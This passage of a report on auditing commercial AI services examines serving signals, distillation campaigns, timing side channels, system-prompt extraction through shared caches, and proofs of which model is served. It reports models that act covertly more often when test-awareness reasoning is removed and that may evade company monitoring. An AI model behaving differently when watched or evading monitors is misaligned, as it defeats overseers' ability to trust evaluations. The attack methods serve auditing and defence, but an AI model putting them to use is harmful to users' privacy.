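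In one comparison of audit methods, access to sampling probabilities counts as "grey-box", between ordinary queries and full access to the model. The probabilities allow only one technique beyond those possible with ordinary queries, a more efficient search for inputs that cause failures. Auditors need the weights or equivalent access to study the model's internal computation or retrain it to reveal dormant abilities, and they need documentation and data to examine how the developer built it. The training data could also show more directly than the probabilities whether the model had seen a test.

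This objection has become stronger as models have got better at recognising tests. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI systems, describes its experiment on OpenAI's o3. When researchers edited the model's chain of thought to remove reasoning about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Customers can't make such edits. Apollo also cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found signs of test awareness in the model's internal state in 6.5% of cases, although the model mentioned it in only 0.8%.

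Apollo asks for the raw chain of thought, versions with fewer safeguards, permission to retrain the model, and access to its internal state. Its list of minimum requirements doesn't include parameter counts, token counts or timings. The EU code of practice that Apollo cites does list logits among the kinds of access that a developer's own evaluators should have where appropriate.

### What evaluators could and couldn't see

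External evaluators now get more than queries and answers, but their access varies by company and model. Souly and colleagues had the full chain of thought for the Claude models they tested, but not for GPT-5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the raw chain of thought and a version of the model without the usual safeguards.

Auditors still had to take the developer's word on some questions. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it relied on OpenAI's assertions that the company had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR says that an evaluation before release can't establish whether later models are merely getting better at evading the company's monitoring. Establishing this would require "deep access to internal systems".

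Access also came with conditions. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol report. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information. The four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* had no right to approve the publication as a whole, but each could redact its own information. Each could also withdraw without public notice until it had approved any of that information for the report. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment.

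A company can also refuse access. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received models at several stages of development, along with internal security information. A year later, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that AISI had not received that model before its release on 1 September, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model. The previous week, the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

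### A different job

The best reply to Casper and colleagues is that serving metadata and deep audits have different purposes. A deep audit examines a model thoroughly at one time, with the developer's cooperation. A customer can monitor the public service every day without asking for access. If monitoring raises an alarm six months after an audit, the auditor has reason to check whether the findings still apply. The customer doesn't need to know how the model works internally, and the developer can restrict what the customer publishes only through its terms of use.

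*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a related argument that ordinary queries are the minimum for an informative audit because they provide evidence about the specific system. It says the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how that system would behave in practice. The guarantee is too strong if the system may have changed since the test, if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test, or if the auditor has used an unfaithful reseller. Change and identity tests can help with system changes and unfaithful resellers, but not with a model that recognises the test.

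The reply also applies only to services that outsiders can use. An ordinary customer can't collect token counts from a restricted model such as Mythos 5.1, time its answers, or compare its behaviour from one month to the next.

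## What leaks, and whom it harms

Rivals, eavesdroppers and people who want to misuse a model can read the same signals as an auditor. The developer could lose trade secrets, its users could lose privacy, and the public could face more misuse. Researchers have demonstrated the harm to users most clearly.

### What a rival gains from design facts

A rival gains little from most of the design facts that outsiders can infer. OpenAI and several other developers publish their tokenizers, and Meta built most of Llama 3's tokenizer from one of OpenAI's. Developers of open models publish the models' widths, so a rival can already copy designs that are known to work. Elon Musk told investors how many parameters Grok 4 and Grok 5 have, which suggests he didn't think the numbers would help competitors much.

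An outside estimate is worth even less to a rival than a published figure. A rival can't plan a model around a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters, the published estimate for GPT-5.5. Learning a cheaper attention design would be more valuable because it lowers running costs, but Epoch AI couldn't tell from its timing curves which one Claude uses.

### Why logprobs help to copy a model

A rival who wants the model's abilities can copy its behaviour without knowing its design. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Adversarial distillation is the same technique used without permission from the teacher's owner.

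Logprobs make distillation more efficient because they contain more information than the text. At each position, training reduces one of these two quantities:

$$\ell_{\text{text}} = -\ln q_y \qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{prob}} = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the teacher's probability for token $i$, $q_i$ is the student's, and $y$ is the token the teacher sampled. If the teacher answered the same prompt many times, the average of the first quantity would approach the second. The student therefore learns the same thing from logprobs as from the text, but without the randomness of sampling.

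In the earlier example, the text "The sky is blue" shows a student model only that "blue" is a possible continuation. Logprobs also give the probabilities of "blue" (70.5%), "clear" (25.9%) and "falling" (3.5%). Estimating the 70.5% from text alone, with a standard error of one percentage point, would take about 2,080 answers.

The real saving must be much smaller than that. A student model trains on many different texts and can learn from similar passages, so it doesn't need 2,080 copies of each one. OpenAI returns at most 20 logprobs per position, and comparing probabilities token by token is awkward if the two models have different tokenizers. The calculation explains why logprobs help, but it doesn't measure how much better a copied model would be.

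Rivals can also copy a model without access to its internal probabilities. According to *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, authorised distillation may use the teacher's internal probabilities, whereas adversarial distillers often have only its outputs. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that data easily obtained from current APIs was enough to copy reasoning ability from closed models. After further training with reinforcement learning, student models trained on this data improved as much as those trained on the full hidden reasoning.

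### The distillation campaigns reported in 2026

The largest detailed disclosure is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February. It accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that these came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,400 to 25,000 per exchange. The last column applies that rate to each company:

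| Company | Exchanges | What it sought from Claude | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Written-out reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe rewordings | 1.4–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use, vision | 32–85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | 122–325 billion |

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Lambert's estimate. It compares the estimate with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for supervised fine-tuning, one stage of training its R1 model. CNAS concludes that the extracted tokens would exceed this "by orders of magnitude" even if divided among the three companies. That may be roughly true of MiniMax, whose share would be 19 to 51 times the 6.4 billion tokens, but DeepSeek's share would be less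 than 6.4 billion.

None of these three campaigns could have used Claude's logprobs, because Anthropic's API doesn't return any. The companies wanted text, and Anthropic doesn't mention them collecting token counts or timings. The only metadata it mentions is from the distillers' own requests, which it used to trace some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and to match others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

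In September, a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, and listed OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash among the targets. Both models have offered logprobs, which could have played a part. But the four methods that CNAS describes all use the teacher's text: generating training data, extracting reasoning, cleaning data and grading the student's answers.

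The other disclosures are also mainly about reasoning. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) discusses distillation, and CNAS puts one campaign the group documented at over 100,000 prompts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who began to extract protected reasoning in early July. They manipulated the interactions so that the model reproduced the reasoning, without breaking its encryption.

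The distillers' gains are much harder to establish than what they collected. A direct test would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which CNAS estimates would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this, but so could companies investing in useful skills. The accusers also have their own interests. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete with the accused companies, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips.

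The companies' defences concentrate on protecting their models' reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that early evidence suggests new methods cut the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99%. O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra.

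O'Shei also reports that OpenAI protects the exact wording because student models trained on exact reasoning did better on coding and defensive security tasks than those trained on summaries, even after light reinforcement learning. This seems to conflict with the result of Javaheri and colleagues, perhaps because their attackers reconstructed approximate reasoning, which may be far more detailed than a summary, or because the amount of reinforcement learning differed. In either case the valuable material is text, so withholding logprobs would do little to protect it.

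### What a stream reveals about its user

Encryption hides the words of a conversation from an internet provider or anyone else on the network, but not the size and timing of each packet. Because services stream answers as the model generates them, packet sizes and timing depend on the content.

In 2024, Weiss and colleagues found a leak through the length of the text in each packet. Carlini and Nasr (2024) report in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* that services have since patched it, but they found another leak through timing. Speculative decoding and similar techniques produce predictable text faster than difficult text, so the timing of an answer depends on its topic.

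On the ChatGPT website, Carlini and Nasr could tell medical questions from programming questions 79% of the time with GPT-4 and 82% with GPT-4o, where guessing would give 50%. They identified which of ten languages the model was writing in about half the time, against 10% for guessing. Both tests used packet sizes as well as timing. On open-source systems, they could also recover numbers hidden in a prompt, but only if they controlled part of the user's request.

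Two Microsoft researchers, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), got stronger results a year later in *Whisper Leak*. They tested 28 models, looking for conversations on a sensitive topic among 10,000 times as many on other subjects. For many of the models, they found 5–20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. If 100 of a million conversations were about money laundering, an observer with that accuracy would pick out 5 to 20 people and wrongly accuse nobody. But real traffic may be more varied than the test data, and a false alarm rate of only one in 100,000 would add about ten innocent people.

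Providers can pad packets with random data, group several tokens together or insert extra packets. McDonald and Bar Or found that all three help but none protects completely. OpenAI pads its chunks by default. Claude 3's servers sometimes grouped tokens, which at first limited Carlini and Nasr to 60% accuracy in telling two known messages apart. They reached 100% once they took packet sizes into account.

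A service could also send data at a fixed rate, filling the gaps with empty messages. Carlini and Nasr calculated that sending a message every 10 milliseconds would add almost no delay but increase traffic by 50–300%. With a message every 80 milliseconds, the extra traffic fell below 10%, but the delay was 4 to 13 milliseconds per token. Those figures suit the models of 2024. At one token per message, an 80-millisecond interval allows 12.5 tokens per second, so a service that generates 100 per second would have to put several in each message or make its customers wait.

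Lawfare describes unofficial resellers that offer Claude at 70 to 90% below the official price. They fund the discount partly by selling logs of customers' requests and the answers they receive to companies that use them for distillation. These logs expose whole conversations, while an eavesdropper learns at most a topic or a language. Some of the resellers also charge for a leading model but secretly send requests to a cheaper one, so the identity tests described earlier protect users as well as researchers.

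### Hidden prompts

Many businesses build products by adding confidential instructions to someone else's model. The model's next-token probabilities depend on all the preceding text, including these instructions. In *Language Model Inversion* (2023), Morris and colleagues showed that these probabilities can help reconstruct a prompt that the user never sees.

Timing can expose hidden prompts too if customers share a cache. In *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested open-source serving software and recovered system prompts with 89.0% average accuracy. This took about 111 requests per token, so a 500-token prompt would take roughly 56,000 requests. In a separate test on software that reuses answers to similar questions, their accuracy in telling whether another user had made a matching request was 81.4% after one attempt and 95.4% after five.

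The researchers also reported cache sharing in Claude, DeepSeek and Azure OpenAI. For Claude, the prompt-caching audit found sharing only within an organisation, so a stranger couldn't exploit it. Song and colleagues suggest sharing stored text only in blocks of several tokens. This is a weaker fix than giving each customer a separate cache, because it makes guessing harder but not impossible.

Auditors might want to read hidden instructions, since changed instructions caused the Grok incidents of 2025. But a method for doing so would also expose the instructions of all businesses that use the model, and sometimes personal information in their prompts. By publishing Grok's instructions, xAI gave auditors similar information without exposing anyone else's.

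### Does knowing the design make misuse easier?

The usual argument that leaks harm the public is about copied models. Anthropic writes that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" its safeguards against uses such as bioweapons development. Frontier Model Forum also warns that distilled models keep strong coding abilities while learning little, if any, of the original's safety training. The concern is plausible because a distiller chooses which answers to copy and can leave out refusals. But neither publication presents tests of a distilled model's safeguards, and the danger they describe comes from copied text, which a rival can use without knowing the original model's width or depth.

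There is little evidence that knowing a model's design helps anyone misuse it. Carlini and Nasr provide a small test of what inside knowledge adds. Without using an open model's weights, they found questions that revealed a digit of a secret number through timing 97% of the time. They then tried to do better with a technique that uses the weights. It worked when there were only a few possible prompts, but produced nothing reliable for large sets of possible secrets. Full access to the weights therefore didn't automatically make the attack stronger, though a privacy attack is limited evidence about weapons or cybercrime.

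Two of the signals could help an attacker more directly. An attacker who knows the tokenizer can list tokens that may be badly trained, and Land and Bartolo warn that such tokens may help people get around safeguards. Logprobs help both testers and attackers search more efficiently for inputs that make a model fail. Attackers can also search without logprobs, so a developer that removes them may slow such searches but can't rely on this to make the model safe.

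### What each defence costs an honest auditor

Auditors can use the timing patterns that expose users to detect changes in a service. Carlini and Nasr found that GPT-4's June 2023 version was equally fast on easy and hard requests, the later preview version was 10% faster on easy ones, and the April 2024 version was twice as fast on easy requests as on hard ones. They also trained a detector on GPT-3.5's timing, and its accuracy suddenly fell to chance after about a month. They took this as a sign that OpenAI had changed how it served the model. A fixed output rate would have protected users from the attack but also hidden these changes from auditors.

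The defences differ widely in what they take from an auditor:

| Defence | Main beneficiary | Loss to an honest auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Padding packets | Users | Almost none |
| Grouping tokens in the stream | Users | Token boundaries and fine timing |
| Fixed output rate | Users | Most differences in output speed |
| Rounding logprobs | Developer | Small changes and the number format |
| Adding noise to logprobs | Developer | More requests for the same accuracy |
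| Removing logprobs | Developer and owners of hidden prompts | Cheap detection of small changes, and probabilities of rare answers |
| Rate limits | Developer | Large tests, but not hourly monitoring |
| Altering answers for suspected distillers | Developer | Possibly the validity of the whole audit |

Padding hides so little from an auditor because the auditor is the customer and can decrypt the stream. The customer's software discards the random characters and still receives every chunk, while an eavesdropper sees only the padded size. Grouping tokens hides the boundaries between them from both the auditor and the eavesdropper. Grouping hindered audits of Claude less than it might have, because outsiders later recovered much of the vocabulary from token counts.

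Rounding logprobs to one decimal place would shift each value by at most 0.05, and therefore the change statistic $S$ by at most 0.1. This would hardly affect the field study by Chauvin and colleagues, who reported only changes above 1.0. But rounding would hide many smaller changes and defeat the number-format test, which depends on much finer differences.

An auditor can average away random noise by collecting more responses. If a provider added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, an auditor would need 100 responses to bring the error in an average down to 0.05. At the GPT-4.1 prices used earlier, this would raise the cost of hourly monitoring from $0.14 to $14 a year. A rival can average too, so noise would slow a rival's efforts to measure the model's design but not prevent them.

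Rate limits are a poor way to separate distillers from auditors, because distillers can spread their requests across many accounts. The campaigns that Anthropic reported averaged about 670 exchanges per account, fewer than the requests its token counter accepts from a single customer in a minute. An honest auditor with one account can't spread the work this way. Limits are more effective against NightVision, which needs about ten billion requests to measure one model.

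Defences that change the answers are worse for auditors than those that hide metadata. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) alters the probabilities from which a model draws its next token, so that its reasoning becomes less useful for training other models while the model still performs well. An auditor who compared the altered probabilities with those of the unaltered model could wrongly flag an honest service. A provider could at least apply the same change for every customer.

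The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. Safety testers could easily come under suspicion because they send many similar prompts, ask models to explain their reasoning or grade answers, and switch to a new model as soon as it comes out. CNAS lists templated requests and rapid switching among the signs of distillation, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that every method it describes also has benign uses. If a provider mistook a tester for a distiller, the tester would be evaluating answers that ordinary users never receive, and might not find out.

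Anthropic has been more open about the effects of its restrictions on reusing hidden reasoning. According to its *Preserved thinking*, API customers of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can no longer change the earlier part of a conversation and still send back the encrypted reasoning that followed it. The API returns an error unless the customer agrees to drop the reasoning. Evaluators who alter a conversation partway through to see how an agent reacts must therefore test the model without that reasoning.

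On these two models and on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a second rule lets only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, use it. If another auditor tries to repeat a test by continuing the same transcript from an unlinked account, the API drops the reasoning without returning an error, so the auditor may get a different result from an unchanged model.

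## Deciding who gets which signals

A provider can give a signal to only some people. This is a form of structured access, which *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes as letting people use a model without handing it over. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and sets two kinds of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what, while modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering it or building their own version.

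Shevlane preferred controlled access to publishing selected information because a developer can close an account but can't take back information that people have passed on. With serving metadata, the ability to withdraw access affects auditors more than rivals. A rival has to measure a model's width only once, but an auditor who monitors a service for changes needs new logprobs every day and has to stop when the provider withdraws them.

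In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published studies, interviewed researchers and recommended that developers build a "research API". Trusted outside researchers could use it to see logits, keep working with one version of a model after newer ones come out, and know which model is answering. Each project would get only the access it needs. Bucknall and Trager wanted developers to share details such as a model's size only with the most trusted researchers, because rivals can aim for a known size.

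### Access levels proposed in 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four levels of assurance for audits of leading developers. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Access to the model | What an audit can establish | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries, chain of thought and logits | Obvious dangers and failures, relying heavily on the company's statements | $300,000–600,000 |
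| 2 | Some internals and samples of logs | Whether the deployed model matches the audited one | $1 million or more |
| 3 | All internals, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | As level 3, plus evidence from the hardware | Deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

They thought that only the first level was achievable when they wrote in January 2026. At level 2, auditors would use "statistical model signatures" to match the deployed model to the audited one. The change and identity tests described earlier are candidates for this.

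The cheapest audit costs as much as tracking the logprobs of about two million endpoints for a year at the rate Chauvin and colleagues calculated. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company in depth from time to time and software to monitor its API continuously. They also want an audit's conclusions to stop being valid when the system changes materially. The field has not agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review.

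*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three levels of access and put logprobs in the second. It treats logits as deeper access that can expose a model's width, while the other paper, which shares two of its authors, includes them in the minimum. Neither position matches the market, where any customer can get logprobs from GPT-6 Sol but no customer can get them from Claude. Charnock and colleagues also note that logprobs help evaluators who have little time, because they reduce the random variation in results and so a test needs fewer samples.

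Developers' own programmes are less systematic. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, OpenAI selects outside testers through an application process and commissions their work, with some doing only five to ten hours a year. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) reports that some developers subsidise researchers' API use. A subsidy makes large tests affordable but doesn't by itself let researchers see anything a paying customer can't.

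### Signal by signal

The table below applies the evidence from the earlier sections to each signal. Italicized entries are inferences, and the others rest on published findings or recommendations.

| Signal | Use in an audit | Main leak | Plausible holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream chunks | Finding token boundaries, if the service sends single tokens | Topics of users' conversations, to eavesdroppers | *Everyone, with padding* |
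| Input and output token counts | Comparing costs and noticing a new tokenizer | Much of the vocabulary | *Everyone* |
| Reasoning-token counts | Checking bills and noticing longer reasoning | *How much work the model puts into an answer* | *Everyone for the counts, contracted evaluators for the reasoning itself* |
| Logprobs of the top few tokens | Detecting small changes cheaply | Number format, and help with copying the model | *Everyone, with rate limits* |
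| Complete logits | Estimating the probability of rare answers | Width, final layer and hidden prompts | Vetted researchers (Bucknall and Trager) or contracted evaluators (Brundage and colleagues) |
| Length limits | Separating cut-off answers from wrong ones | *Very little* | *Everyone* |
| Response times | Detecting shared caches and changes in serving | Topics of conversations, and hints about attention design | *Everyone, since customers can time answers themselves* |

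Many signals should be available to everyone, because a provider that gave logprobs to only a dozen vetted accounts could serve those accounts the advertised model and other users a cheaper one. Vetted access is better suited to questions about the model itself, such as how likely it is to give a rare harmful answer.

The hardest decision is who should get the top few logprobs. They make distillation more efficient, but the distillation campaigns reported in 2026 mainly sought text. For some models, nothing else detects small changes as cheaply. A provider could compromise by returning logprobs for only the first token of each answer. Logprob tracking records only those, while a distiller would need a separate request for every further token. This would not help with models that always reason before answering.

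### Change logs, fingerprints and trusted testers

A changelog gives auditors some of the information they would get from the signals, without exposing any of them. Together AI's changelog, for example, confirmed a model replacement that outsiders could otherwise only have suspected. But a provider can't log changes it hasn't noticed, such as those caused by Anthropic's 2025 bugs.

Customers can see from a version fingerprint, like the one OpenAI used to return, that something has changed but not what, and they have to trust the provider to update it. A hash of the weights would be harder to misuse, because it changes if even one weight changes. Evaluators with access to the weights could record the hash of the model they tested, and customers could later compare it with the published one. The comparison would still not prove that the provider's servers were running those weights.

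Someone other than the auditor can also run the test. Shevlane suggested that a researcher could send an analysis tool to the developer, who could run it on the model and return the results. The researcher would then have to trust the developer, so Bucknall and Trager discussed using an independent organisation as an intermediary. It could confirm that a model's width matched the developer's records without publishing the width.

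A secure enclave, a protected area of a chip where the computer's owner can't access a running program, can reduce how much auditors and developers have to trust each other. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried evaluations in enclaves on Nvidia H100 chips, using software from the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small systems that weren't in public use. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties have to be online at the same time, and that such tools need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for large models.

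A provider could prove which model produced every answer by running its whole public service in enclaves. According to *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), this reduces performance by about 20% on an H100 and works only on certain Nvidia chips. Companies that use Google's or Amazon's chips would have to redesign their systems. Purely cryptographic proofs work on any hardware, but existing proof systems need a model that calculates only with whole numbers, which is inefficient on modern chips.

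### How IMMACULATE works

Guo and colleagues avoid most of this cost by requiring proof for only a small random sample of answers. Their method has four steps:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision version of its model. This commits it to one set of weights without revealing them.
2. For every answer, the server keeps a record of the scores from which it chose each token, and sends the customer a hash of that record. The record takes about a kilobyte per token, and the server can delete it after a set period.
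3. The auditor sends requests that look like any customer's, and asks for proof only after receiving the answer. By then the server can no longer change its record unnoticed.
4. The server reruns the request on the committed model and measures how far the new scores differ from the recorded ones. It sends the auditor the distribution of these differences, with proof that it calculated them correctly.

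Rounding differences would eventually make the rerun's text diverge from the original, so Guo and colleagues force the rerun to choose the same tokens and compare the probabilities at each position:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left|p_i - p_i^*\right|$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ in the original run and $p_i^*$ its probability in the rerun. The result is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Large differences are rare when the provider is honest:

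| What the server ran | Differences above 0.1, Llama 3 70B | Differences above 0.1, Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| The claimed model in 16 bits | 0.017% | 0.17% |
| The claimed model in 8 bits | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| A smaller model from the same family | 11% | 28% |

A single answer often contains too few large differences to prove anything. With a threshold meant to flag fewer than 1 in 100,000 honest answers, the method flagged between 1.3% and 10.3% of answers from 8-bit versions, and between 42% and 99% of answers from smaller models. The 1-in-100,000 rate is an extrapolation, because none of the few thousand honest answers in the experiments was flagged.

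Low detection rates are enough if the auditor checks many answers. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the method catches 1% of the dishonest answers. The chance of at least one detection in 3,000 audited requests is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1 \times 0.01)^{3000} \approx 0.95$$

To protect honest providers, Guo and colleagues suggest allowing up to three flags in each day's 3,000 audits. Under this rule, the cheating provider would fail on about 35% of days and have about a two-in-a-million chance of passing every day for a month. An honest provider would fail on fewer than one day in ten million.

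Keeping the records reduced the number of tokens the servers could generate per second by 0.3% to 1.0%. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer. At a service with a billion requests a day, 3,000 proofs would take no longer than 2.7 million ordinary answers, or 0.27% of the day's total.

According to the abstract, the auditing method needs no trusted hardware, but the prototype produces its proofs inside an enclave on an ordinary processor. This is much easier to arrange than moving the whole service into enclaves. Cryptographic proofs could replace the enclave, but with substantially more overhead.

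### What the proof leaves out

IMMACULATE is designed to catch providers that cheat to save or make money. It excludes substitutions that cost the provider more than the claimed model and assumes that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests. If a provider used an 8-bit version for only 1% of requests and the method caught 1% of those answers, the daily rule would have less than a 1% chance of catching it in a month.

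Hidden instructions would be a further problem for safety evaluators. The proof treats the customer's prompt as the model's entire input, so a provider that adds its own text would have to commit to that text as well. Without such a commitment, the proof couldn't have shown whether xAI was running the instructions it had published for Grok.

Guo and colleagues argue that the method also detects false token counts, because a server that adds empty steps is in effect running a different model. They prove this mathematically but didn't test it. They also point out that CoIn, the sampling audit described earlier, can accept hidden text written by a cheaper model, whereas their own proof ties each token to the committed weights. Neither method would flag a provider that told the right model to think for longer than necessary.

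The IMMACULATE experiments covered four open models on the researchers' own hardware. On a commercial service, the provider would have to commit to its model, keep the records and produce the proofs, so an outsider can't use IMMACULATE without the provider's agreement.

### Terms of service

An auditor may be able to see a signal but not be allowed to analyse it. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (March 2026) compared the terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT. All six prohibit reverse engineering, though each has special cases. Only DeepSeek lets users train models on its output. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) compared five providers' terms from November 2025 and found that strictness varies in other respects too.

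Timing an answer or comparing two bills looks like ordinary use, but reconstructing a vocabulary or a model's width is much closer to what most people would call reverse engineering. Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's permission before measuring its models. An auditor without permission could lose their account even if the provider never sued.

### The safe-harbour proposal

In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked developers for two commitments in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed agreed rules for disclosing what they found. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. To prevent abuse of this second protection, trusted universities or non-profits could approve the accounts, or companies could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. According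 to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support.

The largest developers didn't take up the proposal in full. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that none of them offered comprehensive protection. A month later, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presented legal wording that companies could adopt and proposed a centre to pass reports of flaws to every affected developer.

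The closest thing to an industry standard is a safe harbour for AI research from HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws. Customers that adopt it commit to refrain from legal action and to make limited exceptions to their terms of service. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic among its customers, but this doesn't mean Anthropic has adopted the safe harbour.

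Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, the protection applies to research on a company's own systems that the researcher reports to the company. Someone who publishes weekly measurements of many services without first reporting them might not qualify. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, is narrower. It covers testing done solely to find a reportable vulnerability, and a silent model update may not count as one.

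American researchers can't count on legal protection. In 2022, the US Justice Department said it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

Contracted evaluators can negotiate protection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), published in September, suggests writing a safe harbour into the evaluation agreement but warns that this could make agreements slower and more expensive to conclude. That clause would not protect an outsider with a customer account. In November, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) still listed loss of access and legal threats among the risks for researchers who probe models.

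### Access under EU law

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The code doesn't say which kinds of access each standard includes, but they believe the three standards correspond to their own three levels of access. On that reading, a company could meet the best-practice standard without giving evaluators logprobs.

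The code is more specific about time, and describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) reports that the Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations and require corrections. It can also restrict a model's availability and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

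A regulator with these powers can ask for a model's size or update history instead of inferring them from timings. But its capacity is limited. The unit responsible for evaluations has 36 people (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The powers belong to the Commission, so they don't entitle independent researchers to logprobs or any other signal.

### Who controls access?

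If developers decide which researchers are vetted, they can favour people unlikely to embarrass them. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to join its programmes. The impression came from informal discussions, so it is weak evidence of favouritism. Rejected applicants couldn't check whether it was true because companies had no duty to give reasons. Brundage and colleagues write that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries.

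Someone other than the developer could decide who gets which signals. Longpre and colleagues would let universities or non-profits approve accounts. Bucknall and Trager suggested a board independent of the developer's research activities, although it might still be part of the company. Brundage and colleagues want an outside body that sets standards and can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, as happens in American financial auditing. They also want payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. Shevlane wrote that governments could require a minimum level of access for outside researchers. The EU has gone furthest in this direction, but its code leaves that minimum vague.

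Developers can also withdraw access. Brundage and colleagues propose contracts that specify when this is allowed and send disputes to an independent mediator. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would draw negative conclusions, as financial auditors do. This would pressure a company only if its customers, insurers or regulators paid attention to the audit. Access that is open to everyone can be withdrawn just as easily unless the developer has a legal duty to maintain it. Gemini customers reported losing logprobs overnight, and a contract could at least have required notice.

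The main argument against open signals is that a provider can't limit them to honest users. This matters little for token counts, because rivals gain little from a tokenizer. Restricting timings to vetted customers wouldn't stop an eavesdropper, who can time packets without an account. The objection is strong for complete logits, because closing an account wouldn't undo what its owner had already learned about the model's design.
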